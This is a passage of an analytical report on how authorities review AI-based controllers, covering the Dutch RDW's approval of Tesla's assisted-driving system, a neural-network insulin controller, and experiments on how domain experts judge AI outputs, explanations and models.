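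The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles without setting technical requirements for the AI itself. Its October 2026 paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes an AI management system that would sit beside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The manufacturer would have controlled processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. Authorities would not need product-specific AI test procedures, and manufacturers could update a model without a new approval. The proposal is technology-neutral and would suit auditors who already know how to examine a company's processes. But an auditor who confirms that a manufacturer has a procedure for separating training data from test data may still not know whether its staff followed it for the model in question. Someone has to look at the data to check that, and there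 would be fewer occasions to do so if updated models didn't need new approval.

A clause based on ISO/IEC 17020 would avoid most of these problems. It could require knowledge of how the product is made, how people use it and how it fails, whatever the technology. An assessor of a conventional brake controller would then need to know about electronics, software and worn brake pads, and an assessor of a learned one would also need to know about training data, leakage and distribution shift. The clause would not need amending whenever the technology changed, but an authority would still have to decide what counts as sufficient proof.

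## How real learned controllers have been reviewed

The rules mostly let authorities decide how much their assessors must know about deep learning, so actual reviews are the best guide to practice. The fullest recent example is from April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's driver assistance system. The RDW has published a fair amount about its tests, but not whether any of its reviewers had expertise in machine learning.

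### Tesla's system and the Dutch approval

Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in autumn 2026. It uses cameras to steer, accelerate and brake in towns and on motorways. Tesla said it was trained on billions of kilometres of real driving (Electrek, 2026). The driver remains responsible. According to the RDW, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once, and sensors check that their eyes are on the road. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings temporarily loses access to the system.

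Tesla approached the RDW in late 2024, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), and received approval on 10 April 2026. The approval rests partly on UN Regulation 171. Where the system departs from that regulation, the RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's general vehicle approval rules, which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes as an exception for technology without harmonised rules. The manufacturer must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Until the member states vote, the approval is valid only in the Netherlands, though other member states may recognise it for their own territory.

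The Finnish authority, Traficom, identifies two departures from current rules. Drivers do not have to keep their hands on the wheel, which the rules allow only on motorways, and the car may adapt its speed to the traffic around it.

The RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which it published after the minister answered questions in parliament on 16 June 2026.

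| Part of the review | What the RDW has made public | What its explanation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | More than 1,000 runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, including busy towns and extreme weather | Results, pass criteria, share of runs at night |
| Tesla's driving data | 1.8 million km driven in Europe; the RDW checked that the data were complete, verifiable and accurate | The data, and who was driving |
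| Tesla's statistics | "Data experts" at the RDW reviewed the analysis independently | Their number, qualifications and findings |
| The neural network | Nothing specific | Whether anyone examined the training data or their separation from the test data |
| Monitoring of the driver | Continuous and strict | How reliably it works |
| Use after approval | Monthly instead of yearly reports from Tesla | The reports |

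The "data experts" are the only specialists the RDW mentions. They could be statisticians who have never trained a network, or people at level 4 who could have reproduced Tesla's results. They may have examined the training data and kept their findings confidential, since manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

Even a programme of 1,000 runs cannot show on its own that failures are rare. If all 1,000 runs were independent and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 3 in 1,000. With a supervised system, the driver is supposed to catch the remaining failures, so the safety argument depends heavily on how well the car monitors the driver. In April the RDW wrote that this monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it wrote "at least as safe as", a weaker claim that is closer to the legal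 test.

The RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or say how much of that distance was driven with the system switched on. Western Europe has very roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres driven. Even if the cars had three times that death rate, there would be about a 70% chance of no deaths in 24 million kilometres. This record is therefore reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but not about rare fatal ones.

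Tesla's own studies have a different weakness. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined them for a Reuters investigation, republished by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla had compared its professional drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving without it, so any difference could come from the drivers. It also had too few miles with the system, in the tens or hundreds of thousands, to compare crash rates. Instead, it counted events such as hard braking and honking, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger.

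The RDW describes a similar comparison, between recent Teslas without the system and test vehicles with it. Its data cover 1.8 million kilometres, more than the sample the researchers described, so it may have had better data. But the RDW has not explained how it allowed for differences between the drivers. An assessor needs a good grasp of study design to raise this problem, and being able to train a network would add little.

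Tesla had also sent the RDW American safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reported that infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans refused to pause or reopen the approval. The RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The driving data in the RDW's June explanation are all European.

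### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, sent the RDW nine questions six days after the approval. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) challenged the RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC wrote that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that mandatory systems such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. This is a fair objection to the RDW's statement, but it does not show that the approval was wrong, because Article 39 requires only equivalent safety.

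ETSC's concern about overreliance, where people accept a system's output even when it is wrong, is more serious for the approval itself. It cited the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. Drivers tend to pay less attention as a system appears more capable, and a test programme with professional drivers would reveal little of this. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes American owners who defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves. Drivers in the Netherlands must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on, but it is unclear how much effect that has after months of use.

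ETSC also asked how the RDW had dealt with two American investigations into FSD, one about running red lights and the other about failing to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs the cameras. The RDW's general position is that American and European software versions are not comparable. For a learned controller, a different version number is weak evidence of different behaviour, because two networks trained on much of the same data can share weaknesses. To find out how far the versions differ, someone would have to examine Tesla's development records, and they would need level 3 to know what to look for.

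ETSC's nine questions show what road safety experts notice without help. They include questions about night driving, roads in other member states, and a driver holding a phone. Some of these are, in everyday language, questions about distribution shift. None of the nine concerns training data or the separation of training from testing.

In June ETSC wrote to transport ministers across the EU, urging them not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered its questions and there was real evidence from Dutch roads (*Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). ETSC added that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving such systems, and that it did not oppose the technology in principle.

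The RDW has reasons for withholding some of what ETSC wants. It must protect trade secrets, and publishing every test scenario would help manufacturers prepare a system for those scenarios alone. Neither reason would prevent it from publishing its reviewers' professional backgrounds, without names.

### The emails between Tesla and the RDW

In October 2026, Reuters reported on hundreds of pages of correspondence it had obtained between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) quotes several of the exchanges with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told the RDW that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership". In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour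 account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort. When Tesla argued that its own test reports should suffice, the RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector.

Manufacturers pay for these assessments in the EU, so some argument about the cost is unsurprising. But five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles told Reuters that the tone of the RDW's replies raised concerns about its impartiality. The RDW answered that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence or thoroughness. The published emails show pressure and concessions, but no sign that the RDW altered a test result.

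Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates, and an RDW employee replied by email that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". This concession matters more for a learned controller than for a conventional one, because an update to a neural network can change every parameter, so safety afterwards depends on how Tesla decides what to retest. The RDW may have examined this at another time, and one email is weak evidence about an 18-month review.

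*Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that Tesla also asked for advance information about the planned tests and the names of the safety drivers, and that the RDW agreed. Such a request has ordinary reasons, since tests on public roads need planning. Knowing the route in advance would hardly help the maker of a conventional brake, but the developer of a learned controller could add recordings of that route to the training data, which would cause data leakage. Nothing published suggests that Tesla did this. An assessor at level 3 would still guard against it by keeping some tests unannounced, and the RDW has not disclosed whether it kept any unannounced.

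### Recognition, the speed margin and the EU vote

Popa reports that by September 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves. In October, Latvia became the tenth member state to allow the system, counting the Netherlands. Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

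Several governments objected to a feature that had passed the Dutch review. It let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so a car could travel at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. At that speed it has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. Nedelea reported in October, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, that Germany's transport ministry had agreed to support EU-wide approval with the excess capped at 10%.

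On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved the lower margin at Tesla's request. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese report on the change, adds that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts. The RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works and that the existing approval did not need to be amended. It informed the nine other countries.

No one needed deep-learning literacy to object to the 50% margin. A Belgian safety group reported in September that the system often misreads speed limits, a related problem that does involve the network. Even with a 10% margin, a car can go far too fast if the system misreads the limit.

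The Commission postponed the meeting on Tesla's assisted driving technology to 15 December 2026, when a vote on EU-wide approval is possible, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). However, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes first.

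### A network trained to copy an insulin controller

A network is easier to review when it imitates a controller the reviewers already understand. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested such a network in a randomised crossover trial of people with type 1 diabetes (*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, 2024).

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and adjusts the dose automatically. The university's existing controller used model-predictive control, which predicts future glucose levels with a mathematical model of the body and then calculates the dose expected to give the best result. The researchers trained a neural network to give the same doses as this controller for the same inputs. This is supervised learning with an unusual advantage, because the developers can get the correct answer for any input by running the existing controller.

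Fifteen people completed two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each controller, in random order. Their glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' recommendations differed on average by 0.031 units of insulin per hour. The network needed about a sixth as much computation as the original, which is useful in a small battery-powered device.

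The main benefit for a reviewer is that the error has a clinical meaning, so a diabetes specialist can judge whether a difference of 0.031 units per hour matters without knowing anything about parameters or layers. The clinical evidence for the original controller also supports the network, to the extent that the network copies it accurately.

The average could still hide a few large differences, perhaps after a sensor fault or during hard exercise. Small differences can also build up, because each dose changes the glucose readings that the next dose depends on. A reviewer at level 3 would ask for the largest difference found in a deliberate search, and for simulations in which the network controls glucose for weeks. Even a perfect copy would repeat the teacher's mistakes, and fifteen people over 20 hours are far too few to reveal rare failures.

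The trial was a pilot study and did not authorize the sale of the device. The FDA does not normally publish its reviews of experimental devices, so the expertise of this one's reviewers is not public. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on plans that let manufacturers describe future changes to an AI-enabled device and then make them without a new application each time. If a later version of the network learned from patients' results to do better than the original controller, reviewers could no longer treat the original's outputs as the correct answers, and review would become much harder.

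### Assessors in a rail research project

The German project safe.trAIn, which wrote the example safety case for a driverless regional train, involved testing and certification organisations during the work. Early involvement lets developers find out what evidence an assessor would accept before they spend years collecting the wrong kind. It also lets assessors learn about neural networks from the people building them. But an assessor who has helped shape a safety argument is no longer independent of it, so someone else would have to assess a real train.

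The project was research and did not end in an approval decision. By late 2026, apparently no European authority had approved a neural network to replace the driver's lookout on a mainline passenger train. Driverless metros have run for decades, but they mostly depend on closed tracks and conventional signalling. Rail therefore has no approval comparable to the RDW's.

### Borrowed expertise and specialist staff

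An authority that lacks the right specialists can borrow them from another agency. In 2010 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating reports that Toyota cars had accelerated unintentionally, and some people suspected the electronic throttle. NHTSA had very little expertise in electronics and software, so it asked NASA to examine the system. The throttle contained no neural network, but a regulator without deep-learning specialists would face much the same difficulty with a learned controller.

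NASA's engineers studied the circuits, analysed the source code and tested cars for electromagnetic interference, while NHTSA contributed its knowledge of vehicles and drivers' complaints. The results, published in February 2011, identified no electronic fault that could explain dangerous acceleration at high speed. NASA added that a system this complex could not be proved free of such faults, and that not finding one did not rule them out.

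The arrangement provided expertise for one investigation, and NHTSA would have needed to repeat it for the next. In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that NHTSA set up a standing advisory panel with experts in software, electronics and human factors. Such a panel could also help an authority decide when it needs outside help, which is difficult for people who do not know how a technology typically fails.

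Agencies can lose permanent specialists to budget decisions. In 2025 NHTSA lost a large part of its workforce through dismissals and voluntary departures, including people from its small office for automated vehicles. The FDA dismissed medical-device staff in February 2025, including reviewers who worked on AI, and asked some of them to return within days. Overall headcounts are a poor guide to the effect, because an agency may have only a handful of people who can question a developer's training data, and losing two or three of them matters far more than losing as many general staff.

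### Whether other reviewers would have decided differently

These cases show much of what reviewers did, such as how long the RDW tested and which parts of Toyota's throttle NASA examined. They are much less useful for judging whether the reviewers' expertise affected the outcome, because few include a second, independent decision to compare with the first.

At least eleven member states, including the Netherlands, had allowed Tesla's system by mid-November, but most of the others relied on the Dutch review, so their agreement adds little evidence. Denmark comes closer to a comparison between reviewers. Its road authority recognised the approval on 10 June 2026, while the Danish motoring association FDM reported that its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026). FDM had a different role and did not have to apply Article 39, so the disagreement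 may be unrelated to what either side knew about deep learning.

Toyota's software received a second examination for a 2013 court case in Oklahoma, where software experts working for the plaintiffs testified that defects in the code could cause unintended acceleration. They had more time with the code than NASA, and the plaintiffs were paying them, so their expertise is only one possible reason they reached a different conclusion. To isolate the effect of expertise, an authority would have to give the same safety case to two teams with different training and keep them apart until both had decided.

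## Experiments on domain experts who are given explanations

Researchers can isolate the effect of expertise by showing the same AI output to people with different training. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News, August 2026) describes one such experiment. Non-experts accepted AI advice about skin disease even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught the errors. If the same were true of certification, a domain expert with very little deep-learning literacy could certify a learned controller. That depends on what the clinicians did, and on whether recognising a wrong answer takes the same skill as judging the model that produced it.

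### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the news item, reports two online experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. A neural network's prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. In the second, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was wrong on two or three. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

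All participants answered with and without the AI. Some saw only its prediction and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written account from a large language model. The table shows how each kind of advice changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
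|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations made lay people follow the AI more closely, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone. They pointed to features such as an irregular border, which a harmless mole can also have.

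By contrast, wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. But without help, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The physicians saw about 306 wrong predictions in total on the four diseases the experiment focused on. At their unaided accuracy, they would have got about 35 of these cases right, which is too few to measure a moderate harmful effect with any precision.

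Accuracy also does not measure one kind of deference. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would score zero both times. The physicians were clearly willing to adopt the AI's suggestions, since its advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 points overall. It is therefore generous to say that they "caught the errors" when the result shows only that their accuracy did not fall.

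The comparison with medical students is fairer, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. But a physician who ignored the AI entirely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right each time, would get two such cases wrong and count as deferential with a probability of 0.885², or about 78%. The share of deferential participants was about 7 points higher among the students, which could mean that medical experience protects against bad advice, or simply that the students were weaker at dermatology.

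Whether experts see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgment may also matter. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, although final accuracy did not differ. An assessor normally reads the developer's conclusions first. Writing down the expected hazards and failures before opening the safety case would take little effort and could guard against deference.

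### Judging an output and judging a model

To notice that a single output, such as a diagnosis, dose or braking decision, is wrong, a person needs some idea of the right answer for that case. A model is unsound if it fails in some part of its operating domain more often than its developers claim, or if it reaches right answers through a shortcut.

Being able to spot a detector's wrong outputs does not imply being able to judge whether the detector is sound. A sound obstacle detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 will eventually miss something, and an engineer who sees that miss has not shown that the detector is unsound. A network that detects the signal mast instead of the person is unsound, but an engineer who could spot every wrong output might find none at the test site.

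Xu told MIT News that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This plausibly explains how experts catch wrong outputs and why they do it better than lay people. But an expert has no comparable answer in mind for a whole model, and has to infer its soundness from many outputs and from information about the data and training.

### Experiments on wrong outputs

To measure the effect of domain knowledge, Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 native English speakers to each judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in both familiar numerals and those of Kannada, an Indian language. Participants saw three similar images from the training data as an explanation for each reading. They identified 77% of the network's errors in the familiar numerals and 43% in Kannada. They were much better at identifying correct readings,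 at almost 100% in the familiar numerals and 90% in Kannada.

The same people were experts in one script and novices in the other, so differences in intelligence or caution between groups cannot explain the gap. Participants spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, even though they found errors harder to see in the unfamiliar one. They failed to identify nearly a quarter of the errors even in digits they had read since childhood.

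All participants saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped. Ford and Keane cite an earlier experiment with familiar digits in which examples of this kind made people rate errors as less wrong.

Medical training gives a smaller advantage than one might expect from the digits. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

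| Diagnoses on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |
| One right, one wrong | 44% | 41% |
| Both right | 28% | 17% |

These shares imply that specialist training helped: when the advice was wrong, radiologists were right about half the time and the other physicians about 38% of the time. Some of the mistakes would probably have happened without the advice, but nobody worked without it, so the number is unknown.

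Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice that supposedly came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. An assessor who says they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no harder to mislead. Wrong advice was particularly damaging on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart. An expert who checks an output against their own answer will struggle to catch errors in cases where their own answer also tends to be wrong.

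In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested whether marking the relevant area of the X-ray helped physicians who were given AI advice. The marks improved the performance of physicians without radiology training by 5.7%. The 3.4% gain among radiologists was not statistically significant. All the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted every suggestion would have had a perfect score. The result suggests that the marks help non-radiologists use correct advice, but it is not evidence that they help anyone detect incorrect advice.

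Even specialists may gain little from seeing a heat map alongside an AI's prediction. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

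### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

The experiment that most resembles supervising a learned controller took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 doctors, who each examined six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

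The doctors first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended doses. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe recommendations, though juniors asked for a second opinion far more often. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse followed a script to argue that the doctor should change their mind, and two junior doctors then let the unsafe dose through.

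In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The AI screen showed four explanations beside the recommendation, including the patient data that had influenced it most and the predicted effect of a different dose on mortality. Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received 94 fixations on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

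The doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. They also did not return to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised most of the unsafe doses by comparing them with the dose they had just chosen. A developer who cites user satisfaction as evidence that explanations make a system safe should therefore have to show that the users relied on the explanations.

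Nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, a difficulty that also occurs in real control problems. The doctors disagreed widely before they saw any advice. On average, an individual's fluid dose differed by 217 millilitres per hour from the group's mean for the same patient. The researchers therefore counted only extreme doses as unsafe, so 83% is probably an overestimate of how often doctors would stop less obvious errors.

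### Experiments on unsound models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave predictions from deliberately biased models to hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

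Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they were shown a standard model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop, even though they revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

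Clinicians don't need a course in deep learning to know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians in the experiment also had the evidence on the screen, but it didn't help. They may have ignored the explanations, as the intensive-care doctors largely seem to have done, or looked at them without understanding what they implied about the model. They may also have recognized that the model was unsound and still misdiagnosed the patient because they had no better diagnosis to offer. The experiment measured diagnoses, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

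In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject models. For each model, participants saw one image with a heat map and a score for the map's faithfulness. They were told that every model was 97% accurate.

The explanation method fits a simple stand-in model to the network's behaviour around one image. The faithfulness score is the share of slightly altered copies of that image for which the stand-in gives about the same output as the network. The researchers set the score very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. At 0.05, the heat map carries almost no information about the network, wherever its bright area lies.

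One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which required knowledge that the doctors had and the students lacked. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The table shows how much higher the doctors rated one kind of model than another.

| Comparison | Difference in the doctors' rating |
|---|---|
| Map on the relevant area instead of elsewhere, high faithfulness | 1.81 |
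| Map on the relevant area instead of elsewhere, low faithfulness | 1.11 |
| High faithfulness instead of low, map on the relevant area | 0.82 |
| High faithfulness instead of low, map elsewhere | 0.11 |

The first row reflects good judgement, because a faithful map on the wrong part of the image is evidence of a shortcut. The second row reflects a mistake, because the doctors gave considerable weight to the position of the bright area in an unfaithful map, where it should hardly matter. The last two differences were not significant after correction for the number of tests. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

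Computer science students made the same mistake after the researchers taught them to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The heat map's position changed their ratings by 1.5 points when the map was faithful and 1.05 when it was not, while faithfulness changed them by only 0.5 and 0.05. Knowing what the right answer should look like seems to make a well-placed heat map persuasive, even to people who study computing.

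Han and colleagues also concluded that people without domain knowledge based their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it did not involve X-rays. The experiment was small, and its heat maps were drawings placed in clearly right or wrong positions. It also reduced certification to a decision about a model based on a single explained image.

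Even so, the doctors in this experiment gave lower ratings to models whose heat maps highlighted the wrong place, while the clinicians with the biased models gained nothing from similar evidence. This may be partly because the two groups were asked different questions. Someone deciding whether to accept a model has more reason to consider what a heat map implies about future patients than someone diagnosing one patient. An experiment that asked the same clinicians both questions could test this.

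### Explanations adjusted to agree with experts

Developers can make the mistake in the second row of the table more likely by adjusting explanations to match what experts expect. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built explanations for a network that recommends insulin doses to hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Each explanation lists the factors, and pairs of factors, that raised or lowered the dose. To choose it, an algorithm minimises a sum that has roughly this form:

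mismatch with the network's outputs + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

The first term rewards faithfulness. The second penalises explanations that contradict rules doctors and engineers drew up from clinical guidelines, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network had learned the dangerous rule of lowering the dose when blood glucose rises. With λ at zero, the explanation should show this. As λ increases, an explanation that hides it becomes the better solution, and the doctor sees sensible reasons that the network doesn't use.

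This may do no harm if the network itself is sound, and the adjusted explanations may suit a clinician who is choosing a dose. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with them, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. He and colleagues count closer agreement with experts as an improvement, but for a certifier it is one only if the explanations are still as faithful to the network. A domain expert who reviews such explanations should ask how far they mismatch the network at several values of λ, including zero. The expert needs level 3, but not level 4, to think of asking this.

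### Forming an opinion of a whole system

Experts can also form a distorted view of a model when they see many of its outputs. In an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), summarised by Ford and Keane, domain experts who saw correct outputs first reported more trust in the overall system than those who saw errors first. The order did not affect novices, but they overestimated the system's accuracy despite seeing several errors.

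The experts could evidently recognise errors, since an early one put them off. But they gave the early outputs too much weight when they judged the system. A developer could exploit this without hiding anything by showing the controller's best performances first. An assessor can avoid the problem by asking for the cases in random order.

The digit experiment also hints at a gap between the two abilities. Participants found far fewer errors in Kannada than in familiar numerals. But their reported trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts, so it did not simply reflect the number of errors they had noticed.

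### From catching errors to certifying

Most of these experiments tested whether participants could recognize wrong outputs. In the few that tested judgments about a model, participants received much less information than a safety case would provide.

| Experiment | What participants decided | What they saw | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Diagnosis | 12 images, with the AI wrong on two or three | Judging outputs |
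| Ford and Keane | Whether each reading was correct, and trust in the system | 21 images per script, with nine errors | Judging outputs, and the model through a questionnaire |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Diagnosis and quality of the advice | Eight X-rays, two with wrong advice | Judging outputs |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Diagnosis and quality of the advice | Eight X-rays, all with correct advice | Neither, only the use of correct advice |
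| Festor and colleagues | Whether to stop a dose | Six patients, two with unsafe advice | Judging outputs |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Diagnosis | Nine cases, some with biased predictions | Judging outputs of an unsound model |
| Han and colleagues | Whether to recommend a model | One image per model and a stated accuracy | Judging models |
| Nourani and colleagues | Trust in the system and its accuracy | A series of right and wrong outputs | Judging models |

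It is reasonable to expect that experts who can spot a controller's wrong outputs can also help estimate how often it fails. A certifier could have them review a large sample of outputs and count the wrong ones. If they catch most errors, the certifier should be able to estimate the failure rate from the count. Many tasks also have no automatic way to score an output, so someone with domain knowledge has to do it.

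The intensive-care results show how this can go wrong. Let p be the share of a controller's doses that are unsafe. If reviewing doctors stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones, the share of all doses they stop is 0.83p + 0.29(1 − p) = 0.29 + 0.54p. They would stop 29% of the doses from a perfectly safe controller and about 29.5% from one that is unsafe 1% of the time. In a review of 1,000 doses, chance alone could shift the result by nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the review could not reliably distinguish a controller that never gives an unsafe dose from one that does so 4% of the time.

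The false alarms cause this problem, so catching more of the unsafe doses would hardly help. If doctors agreed in advance on what counts as unsafe and flagged only extreme doses, they should raise fewer false alarms, but they would miss moderate errors. A doctor who stops some safe doses may be an acceptable safeguard in a hospital, even though that doctor's reviews give a poor estimate of how often a rare failure occurs.

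A second obstacle is that a controller's failures may be too rare for an expert to see. In the experiments where the AI made mistakes, it was usually wrong in between a sixth and two-fifths of the cases. A serious candidate for approval should fail far less often. If a controller fails once in 1,000 outputs, an expert who reviews 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. The experiments also don't show whether people stay as alert when nearly everything they see is correct.

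Some defects can be detected only across many outputs. Suppose a controller gives every patient 50 millilitres of fluid per hour more than doctors would on average. Individual doctors in the simulated ward typically differed from the group's mean by about 300 millilitres per hour, calculated from the figures that Nagendran and colleagues report, so nobody reviewing a single dose would have grounds to object. Averaged over 1,000 patients, this random variation falls to 300/√1,000, or about 10 millilitres per hour, and a consistent excess of 50 would stand out. Finding the excess therefore requires statistics, and a doctor must then decide whether it is dangerous. Even if a controller agreed with the doctors on average, that would not show that it gives the best dose, because the doctors don't know what the best dose is.

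Domain experts can make the search for failures much more efficient. In the skin experiments, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. A dermatologist could list many such cases in advance, and testing the AI on them would reveal more failures than reviewing the same number of random cases.

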